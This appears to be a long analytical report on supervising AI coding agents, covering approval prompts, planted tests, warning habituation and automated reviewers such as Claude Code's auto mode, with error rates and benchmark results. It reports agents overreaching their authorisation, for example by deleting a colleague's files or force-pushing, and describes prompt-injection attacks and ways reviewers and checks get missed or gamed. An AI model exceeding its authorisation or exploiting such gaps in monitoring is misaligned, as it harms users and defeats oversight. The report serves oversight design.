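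Researchers would also need a scale of risk. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions by whether someone could restore the previous state exactly, make up for the change in another way, recover only with difficulty, or not recover at all. Raters who did not know which group a user was in could then judge how large the possible loss was and who would bear it. Losses to clients and correspondents should be totaled separately because, like the pedestrians in the seat belt studies, those people gain nothing from the user's extra speed. Researchers should count harmful attempts even if automated review blocks them, and calculate the total per user per week so that longer sessions and parallel agents don't distort it.

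People differ so much in how they use agents that the trial should compare each person with themselves where possible. In the study by Dizon and colleagues, differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Let σ² be the total variance of the outcome, ρ the share of it that lies between people, and *n* the number of participants. If half the participants get prompts and half do not, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ²/*n*. If each participant spends one period with prompts and one without, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. With ρ at 0.5, the second design needs a quarter as many people for the same precision.

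Switching would not work for the information about automated review, because people cannot forget that a reviewer exists. The researchers could instead record a month of ordinary use before telling anyone about the reviewer. Adjusting for each person's behaviour in that month would reduce the number of participants needed by about a quarter, under the same assumption.

The result would go directly into the break-even calculation. If informed users delegated twice as much risk as uninformed ones, and the trial's catch rates resembled those in the tester experiment, automated review would lose about 15% of its benefit. If they delegated ten times as much, it would do more harm than good. A ratio close to one, with a narrow margin of error, would be good evidence that people don't compensate for this safeguard.

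A cheaper study may already be possible. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and Team plans but initially left it optional for Enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare what the two groups delegated before and after the change, much as Cohen and Einav did with the staggered seat belt laws. Because the comparison would include people who had never asked for automated review, it would avoid much of the self-selection in the 25% figure. It would also measure what users gave their agents to do instead of how long the agents ran. However, it would not show whether any change came from reassurance or from the relief of having fewer prompts, and Enterprise customers may differ from the rest in other ways.

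## Whether a check can be made hard to game

A check is hard to game if the easiest way to pass it is to supervise. Few existing checks meet that standard, since nudging a steering wheel is easier than watching the road and clicking a button is easier than reading a command. Designers can make the shortcut harder or the supervision easier. Some designs have kept at least part of their benefit as users adapted, although most of the evidence comes from airports and laboratories rather than from people using AI agents.

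### Random timing and cameras

A reminder that comes at fixed intervals also tells users when they can stop paying attention. If watch mode asked for a response exactly every ten minutes, a user could leave for nine minutes at a time and never miss a request. Suppose the requests came at random instead, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives during an absence of *a* minutes is then

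1 − e^(−*a*/10)

This is 39% for a five-minute absence and 59% for a nine-minute one. Having just answered a request would not help the user predict when the next one will come.

Users need some time to respond to a check, which lets them pass without watching the agent. If the check makes a sound and allows 30 seconds, someone can read a novel beside the computer and answer every time, so a prompt reply shows only that the user was nearby. A shorter limit would catch more people who aren't watching, but also more who were watching and had turned to answer a colleague.

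A camera can show whether the user is looking at the agent's work, which is closer to supervision, but getting people to look more carefully is difficult. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several attempts to stop people missing targets that rarely appear. In one, an eye tracker showed people in real time which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but their searches became no more thorough. Making people wait before they could answer did not solve the problem either. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes a test of whether filming people would make them more willing to report a target. According to Becker and colleagues, filming improved detection overall, but people still did worse when targets were rare.

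People can also look straight at something without recognising it. Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students who were searching for rare letters among similar ones. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, so they looked at the other 14% and still answered that nothing was there. A gaze sensor would have counted them as attentive in those cases. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, so a gaze sensor might do better at detecting a hurried search.

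Gaze sensing also means pointing a camera at people's faces while they read their email. Drivers may accept this because a crash could kill them, but someone ordering groceries has much less to gain from it.

### Questions about the agent's work

An attention check could require the user to state what the agent is doing, such as which account it is about to pay from. A user who has not been watching would not know, but if the answer is on the screen, they can copy it without considering whether the payment makes sense. It would be better to have the user explain how the agent's next action differs from what they requested, because this requires the comparison that a supervisor should be making anyway.

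Nobody seems to have tested such questions on users of AI agents, but Becker and colleagues describe related work on visual search. In one experiment, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present, and they found rare targets as reliably as common ones. However, this method also flags an item in every display that has no target. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, people went back to missing rare targets.

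Asking a user to pick the riskiest of an agent's last ten actions might therefore make them compare the actions properly but leave them too willing to judge even the riskiest one acceptable. Users could also guess, which works a quarter of the time with four options, or use a chatbot as a defeat device by having it answer for them, although the chatbot might detect a mistake.

### Interrupting people when something looks wrong

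In February 2026, Li and colleagues compared three warnings in their study of 303 people working with a secretly compromised agent. Some participants saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside each of the agent's answers. The rest saw a dialog box that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge the dialog before continuing.

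Of the participants who got the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 20% of those who got the persistent reminder and 25% of those who got the interrupting alert. Only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer itself. Unlike most real checks, the alert appeared when there was something to find, yet three-quarters of the people who saw it still missed the attack.

Alerts helped most where checking was easy. In a task about cover letters, 6.3% of people shown the disclaimer noticed a problem, compared with 40% of those shown the alert. In a web search task, the shares were 9.8% and 50%. But when the agent had inflated a price in a travel comparison, the alert raised the share only from 7.9% to 15%, and the gain was similarly small in an email task. An interruption gives people a chance to check, but that helps little if they don't know how or if checking takes too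 long.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people saw each warning. It describes groups of about 100 but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the reminder and alert groups had 60 people each, their results differ by only three people, which could easily be chance. Both warnings did much better than the disclaimer on either set of figures, though the uneven groups raise some doubt about whether people were assigned to them at random.

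Annoyance was not a problem in a session of three tasks. Among participants who noticed nothing wrong, those who saw alerts rated the platform 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 4.12 for those who saw the disclaimer. These high ratings are worrying, though, because the participants had just missed an attack.

### Changing how warnings look

If people stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same, designers can keep changing its appearance. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The response faded much less when the warning was polymorphic, meaning its appearance changed. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) extended the experiment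 to five days, and the changing design kept its advantage throughout.

Brain scans don't show whether people obey a warning, so the same group ran a three-week field experiment, published in 2018. The 102 students who completed enough of it installed and ranked three apps a day from what they thought was an independent app store. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as to charge their credit card or delete their photos. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, while for the other 47 it varied among 16 designs, half of them animated.

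Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who saw the fixed warning rejected 55%, and those who saw the changing warning rejected 76%. Varying the warning therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

This is the best evidence that a change of design can slow habituation in ordinary life, but the students had an easier job than an agent's user. They saw about five warnings a day, more than a third of which were risky, and only had to spot one of four phrases from a list they had learned. Sixteen designs that keep people's attention for three weeks at that rate might keep it for only a morning with a busy coding agent. A new design also can't help users who read the command and don't understand it. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Vance advised designers first to be "as judicious as possible with the number of warnings" and only then to add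 visual novelty.

### Fewer and broader decisions

Asking users to approve whole plans is one way to reduce the number of prompts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they evidently read some of the plans. But approving a plan doesn't cover actions that weren't in it, such as one caused by a prompt injection in a web page the agent reads halfway through the job.

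*Options, Not Clicks*, from May 2026, takes a different approach, in which each answer to a prompt covers a limited class of actions. Its program, Conleash, sits between the agent and its tools and classifies each action by what the agent reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. The user can then allow one action or a range of similar ones. If the user lets the agent search anywhere in the sales folder, later searches there run without a prompt. A search of the user's whole home folder, or a deletion, triggers a new prompt.

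Conventional "Always Allow" buttons usually cover everything a tool can do, and most of the study's participants had said they used them just to dismiss prompts. Participants in the experiment gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with conventional buttons. Because Conleash reused earlier answers, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no prompt. The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Conleash flagged 278 of them, while ordinary "Always Allow" permissions would have let them all through.

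Conleash does not make users read its prompts. Someone who approves by reflex will also approve the flagged action, and can choose the widest permission on offer to avoid seeing another prompt. But careless approval does less damage, since it gives the agent only a limited permission. Limiting the damage may be a more realistic aim than making carelessness impossible.

The evidence is still limited because the 16 participants did only a few short tasks with each design, and the study measured which permissions they chose rather than how well they spotted harmful actions. Conleash correctly enforced 45 of 48 absolute rules that participants set in their own words, but instructions such as "don't touch my photos" were too vague for it. Classifying an action took almost five seconds, which would be a nuisance if the agent had to wait before every step. A language model does the classifying,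 and its errors can cause needless prompts or let an action through without one.

### Planted tests at airports

Planted tests come closest to requiring the same work as supervision, because people pass them by catching the kind of problem they are supposed to catch. Airports have used them for at least twenty years, in a system called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes the system. As passengers' bags are X-rayed, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the on-screen picture of between 1% and 4% of the bags.

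A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, the fake threat disappears and the screener must examine the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records which tests each screener catches, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a set level. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

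The tests may also improve detection by making dangerous requests seem more common. In the threshold model with *d* = 2, as before, if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as a needless refusal, the reviewer's best threshold is so high that they catch less than 1% of dangerous requests. If planted tests raise the apparent share of dangerous requests to 3%, a reviewer who adjusts to that share catches 23% of dangerous requests and refuses only about 0.3% of safe ones.

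Becker and colleagues found a smaller benefit in four experiments with students. In the eye-tracking experiment, they scattered 50 planted targets among 150 ordinary trials, and detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not increase. Scattering the planted targets at random worked as well as presenting them in one block. Detection improved even when students got no feedback on the planted targets, though students who got feedback did better overall.

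The tests helped only with the kind of target they contained. Some students had to look for two different letters, but all of their planted targets were the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. If an agent's tests consisted only of commands to delete everything, users might learn to catch those and still approve an innocent-looking script that sends their data to a stranger. Scripts like that are harder to spot, as the browser game showed, so users need the most practice with them.

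*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports less encouraging results. In its two experiments, people searched for targets in images meant to resemble the task of reading mammograms. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and planted ones, which the participants knew about, raised the total to 44%. Planting targets led to more detections but also more false alarms than the usual arrangement, in which two people check every image. The participants probably became more willing to report a target without getting much better at recognising one. They also became slower, taking an average of 22.8 seconds in the first experiment to decide that an image contained no target, up from 13.5. Only 14 people made the initial judgements in each experiment, so these results are imprecise. Being more willing to raise the alarm can still be worthwhile if a missed danger is much worse than a needless refusal,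 but someone has to deal with the extra alarms.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. Unless the airports adopted the system at random, other differences between them could explain some of the improvement. In the United States, performance data from the system are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

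### When screeners recognise the test images

Screeners sometimes catch a test because it looks artificial. A projected image of a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. Some screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* also described threats in places no terrorist would choose, because they would be too easy to find there. If screeners began to look for odd images instead of weapons, they could score well on the tests and miss real weapons.

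Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, investigated how much visual artifacts in test images help screeners find threats. They had 83 screeners at a European airport look for threats in 600 of the airport's test images. Threats at an odd angle, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners who relied on odd angles alone would have caught about a sixth of the tests, whereas the airport's screeners caught 88%.

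Easy placements distorted the scores more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of sparsely filled bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. The researchers suggest projecting more of the threats into cluttered bags, where visible flaws are also much less common.

Screeners can also learn to recognize the test images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Over four years and 1.2 million tests, the average score rose to around 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images.

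They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. So even after years of use, the planted tests still gave some measure of how well screeners detected real items, though they made screeners look better than they were. The planted tests held up far better than the steering-wheel sensor, which drivers learned to satisfy within a month.

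A fake command used to test someone supervising an AI agent is only text, so it needn't have visible flaws, but the context can reveal that it is fake. A command to wipe a database looks out of place when the agent is choosing colours for a web page. A model could write tests to suit each job, but they would probably share a recognisable style. A user who learned that style could refuse the tests and approve everything else. Anthropic's experiment showed that a company can plant a dangerous command safely, although its purpose was to measure attention, not to improve it.

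Users might also come to assume that an alarming command is probably a test. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test. They recommend keeping covert tests partly for this reason.

### What a missed test has to cost

Many checks come with a penalty, such as Autopilot's lockout after repeated warnings. A penalty makes failing worse for the person but does not change what they must do to pass. In the Autopilot study, lockouts became rarer over the month while drivers let go of the wheel more, so when a penalty is attached to a poor measure, people may mainly learn to satisfy the measure. The same penalty gives people a reason to read when it is attached to a planted test.

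Let *c* be the cost of paying attention to a prompt, *F* the cost of missing a test, and π the probability that any given prompt is a test. Assume that attention always catches the test and inattention always misses it. Then attention pays when

π*F* ≥ *c*

If attending to each prompt takes 5 seconds and a missed test locks the user out of the agent for 10 minutes, or 600 seconds, one test in 120 prompts is enough. Tests at airports are slightly more frequent. The table shows how often tests would have to appear in other cases. The 39 seconds in the last row is the median time that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took per decision when they had the full details of the agent's work.

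| Cost of attention | 1-minute lockout | 10-minute lockout | 1-hour lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 in 12 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 720 |
| 20 seconds | 1 in 3 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 180 |
| 39 seconds | 2 in 3 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 92 |

A prompt that users can understand in 5 seconds therefore needs far fewer tests than one that takes 39 seconds. Users whose own files are at risk need less added incentive, because they already have a reason to read.

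Even attentive users miss some tests. If they catch a share *a* of the tests and inattentive users catch a share *b*, the condition becomes π(*a* − *b*)*F* ≥ *c*. Players in the browser game were looking for threats and still missed a third of them. With *a* at two-thirds and *b* at zero, one prompt in 80 has to be a test, and a user who reads everything carefully still gets locked out about once every 240 prompts. More realistic tests are harder to game, but they also lower *a*, so even the most careful users get locked out more often.

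### Judging one person from a few tests

A company or employer might prefer to judge users on their overall catch rate instead of penalising each miss. This takes a surprising number of tests. If a user catches a share *q* of *n* tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

A user who catches 10 of 20 tests has a measured catch rate of 50%, plus or minus 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be 30% or 70%.

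| Tests | Margin around a 50% catch rate | Prompts needed at one test in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 2,400 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 12,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 48,000 |

Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would need 24 working days to complete 20 tests and about half a year to complete 100 tests, by which time their habits might have changed. If an employer took the agent away from anyone who caught fewer than 8 of 20 tests, about 13% of employees whose true catch rate was 50% would lose it through bad luck.

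Airport data show the same limit. Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests a screener must take before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. It took 93 to 189 tests, depending on the half-year, and the number was highest at the end, when most screeners did so well that their scores barely differed. When a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 tests. Screeners took 345 tests in an average half-year, but few users of AI agents would take nearly that many.

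Measuring a whole group is much easier than measuring each person. Anthropic gave each of its testers only one planted command, yet the catch rate of 13.6% has a margin of error of about 2 points. A company could use planted tests to find out which of two prompt designs people read more carefully, without keeping a score for anyone. This would also avoid much of the surveillance. An employer could use an individual record of missed tests in a dismissal, and most users would have taken too few tests for that to be fair.

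### The pressure to switch the check off

The incentive formula assumes that users can't avoid the tests. At one test in 120 prompts, an inattentive user loses an average of 5 seconds per prompt to lockouts, the same time an attentive user spends reading. With 200 prompts a day, both lose about 17 minutes. Bypass mode would save them that time, so a test strict enough to make people read also gives them a reason to turn prompts off. Demand for the Autopilot Buddy seems to have grown in the same way after Tesla made its warnings stricter.

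False alarms add to the pressure because they annoy people who were doing what the check required, such as the Autopilot drivers who got alerts while they had a hand on the wheel. A user who reads a well-disguised test carefully and loses ten minutes to it may be just as annoyed. An employer can forbid bypass mode, as airports can require screeners to take the tests. A company that sells agents to the public has less power, since annoyed customers can switch to a rival that doesn't test them.

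Users would accept strict tests more easily if the tests covered only a few serious actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and the agent did the rest without asking. But the tests would then be very infrequent. If one prompt in 120 is a test, a user who gets five prompts a day would get a test about every 24 days. The formula gives the same answer as before, because it depends only on the share of prompts that are tests, but people tested this rarely may well forget that there are any tests. Planted targets did improve detection in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but they made up between a sixth and a quarter of all trials.

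## Whether software should do the checking

Most approval prompts are for commands that a competent reviewer would allow, and people soon stop giving them much thought. The argument for giving this routine work to software is that a model can review the two-hundredth command as closely as the first, so it can do better than a person who has stopped reading even if it isn't very accurate. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, a model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. However, a model may not know what the user wanted, and people who are left with only the rare, difficult decisions may be badly prepared to make them.

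### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic calls its version of automated review auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It has been the default on most individual and Team plans since August, and Anthropic's current documentation describes it as the usual starting mode on every plan.

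Claude Code takes each action that the agent proposes through the following steps and stops at the first one that applies.

| Step | Kind of action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything the user's own rules cover | Claude Code allows it, refuses it or asks the user, as the rule says |
| 2 | Reading files, and editing files in the project folder | It goes ahead without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests | A reviewing model allows or blocks it |

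There are some exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the reviewing model even if the files are in the project folder, and Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside it. A fixed rule, not the model, handles commands that would delete something as important as the user's home folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains that reviewing every edit would slow ordinary coding. Developers can also inspect and undo edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files.

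Auto mode suspends broad allow rules because allow rules apply at step 1, before the model reviews a command. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program would therefore exempt the commands that can do the most damage from review. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to justify a bad action. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the model can't check whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the explanations and output, the model became worse at catching actions that went beyond the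 user's request.

The review has two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that pass go ahead at once. If the model would block the action, it considers the same material again, reasoning before it answers, and the second answer determines whether the action goes ahead.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, who turns auto mode back on by approving the prompted action. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

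### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

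The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a reviewer that blocked one ordinary action in twelve would be a constant nuisance.

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures but the least precise, because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The model might do worse on those cases.

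In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action.

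Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewing model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, so neither figure estimates how often auto mode misses an agent's ordinary mistakes.

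Trajectory Labs ran another test for Anthropic, using 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Codex's automated review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the review may not account for all of this reduction of about 70%. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

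### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count harm at level 7 or above, but the rate was higher with manual approval at every level Anthropic tested.

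Anthropic doesn't explain why the safety systems flagged a session, and the meaning of these percentages depends on the reason. If the systems flagged sessions for dangerous attempts, whether or not they succeeded, the percentages roughly compare how often each kind of review failed to stop one. If they flagged only completed actions, the sample excludes the sessions where auto mode prevented harm, and the percentages provide little evidence about prevention.

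Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work on live databases, which could create a gap even if both kinds of review were equally good. The comparison still offers some reassurance that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval as people practise it.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

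Auto mode does much worse when a request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and cleaning up old files. Each request had a clear purpose but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model, because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the model missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those the user had authorised.

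Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. But the problem also occurs in other products and newer versions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the overreach respectively. None blocked overreach significantly more often than it blocked authorised actions. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It helped Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which counts as a block.

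The explanation seems to be that the reviewers could not have known the right answer. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, and the agent also deletes a colleague's files. According to the benchmark, the user meant only their own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 overreaching actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any earlier command.

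Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted all the sessions for review again, including those with the 132 actions.

| | Overreach approved, limits unstated | Overreach approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits unstated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
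| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate of 67% differs from the 54% in the original run because the same reviewer gave different answers to the same questions. It missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions in the original run, and 10 and 16 in two later runs. A reviewer this inconsistent is close to guessing, as one would expect if it lacks the information it needs.

Codex's remaining misses have another cause. Its reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of 84 overreaching actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. That policy may be sensible for avoiding disasters, but it can let through actions the user didn't want.

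Stating the limits had an even larger effect on the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that removing the statement of what the user permitted raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched tasks.

A person who reads the prompt has an advantage here, because they know whose files they meant. This suggests having the person state the limits at the start and software enforce them. Yang and colleagues, however, took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so every limit was correct and complete. Real users forget things, and Conleash could not enforce an instruction as vague as "don't touch my photos". In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance later approved more overreach than those who did not.

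Claude Code's reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation. Even a clearly stated instruction may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends using a deny rule, which applies in every mode, for a limit that must hold.

### Sandboxes and better-informed reviewers

A reviewer can also make mistakes because it doesn't know what a command will do. Cursor's Auto-review handles this differently from auto mode by letting its reviewing model open project files, so the model can read a script before the agent runs it. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from Cursor's developers and on artificial dangerous cases, and ran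 cases repeatedly to find the ones where its answer varied. They don't report how many harmful actions it misses, so its accuracy can't be compared with auto mode's.

Yang and colleagues tested how well reviewers judge commands when they can't see the output of earlier ones. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier list. Across ten configurations of nine models, reviewers who knew the limits but couldn't see the output approved 60% of the cancellations they should have blocked. With the output, they approved 4%. Anthropic hides this material to protect the reviewer from an attacker's instructions, but these results suggest that for some kinds of task, hiding it leads the reviewer to approve many more commands it should block.

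Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, go further and let the reviewer see what the command actually does. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but its effect depends on a file in the project, and a badly written one could make it delete the source code. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects. If the model objects, Caper restores the copy. In tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper and at least 35.3% of the time with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built this benchmark themselves. Restoring a copy also can't recall an email, so the method suits work on files better than actions that affect the outside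 world.

Sandboxes don't depend on judgement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs without network access by default and that the operating system enforces the limits of its sandbox. An agent inside the sandbox can't send a password to a stranger, even if a web page has persuaded it to try. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that even an allow rule for a seemingly harmless command such as "find" can permit more than the user intended. Writing rules precise enough to avoid this would be laborious, so Cursor built a sandbox without network access instead.

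Codex combines the two approaches by reviewing only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative to four of the seven actions that the reviewer refused, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and does not check what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete the wrong file.

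A sandbox also takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. But its failures are easier to predict than a model's. A sandbox makes sense wherever the boundary is easy to define, with model review kept for the actions that have to cross it.

### Whether people can judge the cases that are left

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work or follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper adds that people find it hard to switch from quick, habitual decisions to careful analysis in the middle of a task. There may also be a feedback loop. If developers train agents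 on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

The general argument is plausible, but most of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about using AI or other automation, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It doesn't show that people who supervise agents lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference makes the user's job harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

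They also see repeated approval prompts as part of the problem, and their remedies include automatic checks of anything that needs no human judgement. But they want to put much more effort than the companies do into keeping the person capable. Supervisors would regularly do the work without AI, take enforced breaks, and sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's. A supervisor who missed a planted test could be given a rest or retraining.

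Users should find prompts easier to take seriously when they are rare, so an automated filter might help. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and automated review makes errors at the rates Anthropic reported in March. It blocks about 8 of the harmful actions and 40 of the ordinary ones. If every blocked action went to the user, about one prompt in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if the user had to approve everything. In the threshold model with *d* = 2 and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, the share of harmful prompts the user catches rises from less than 1% to about 58%.

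But the prompts would also be harder to judge, because the 40 ordinary actions are the ones that looked most dangerous to the reviewer. If this halves *d* to 1, the catch rate is only 14%.

Sending blocked actions to the user also removes some protection, because the user may approve harmful ones. In the example, automated review alone stops 83% of the harmful actions. If the user catches 58% of those blocked actions and approves the rest, the share stopped falls to about half. In return, nearly all of the 40 ordinary actions can go ahead. That might be acceptable for deleting temporary files but not for publishing passwords. Under auto mode's current rules, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

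Claude Code prompts the user after repeated blocks rather than after every one, and most of these prompts may be false alarms. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.4% would produce twenty wrongful blocks in about 5,000 ordinary actions. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, in which case it will keep making the same mistake. Users who learn this may approve the next prompt without much thought, especially since approving it turns auto mode back on.

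In Claude Code, users can clear some blocks by typing a message that gives permission and names the specific danger, which is harder to do by reflex. Permission to force-push, for example, must include the name of the branch. Each typed permission normally covers only one action. But users can also approve a blocked action from a list, which takes less thought.

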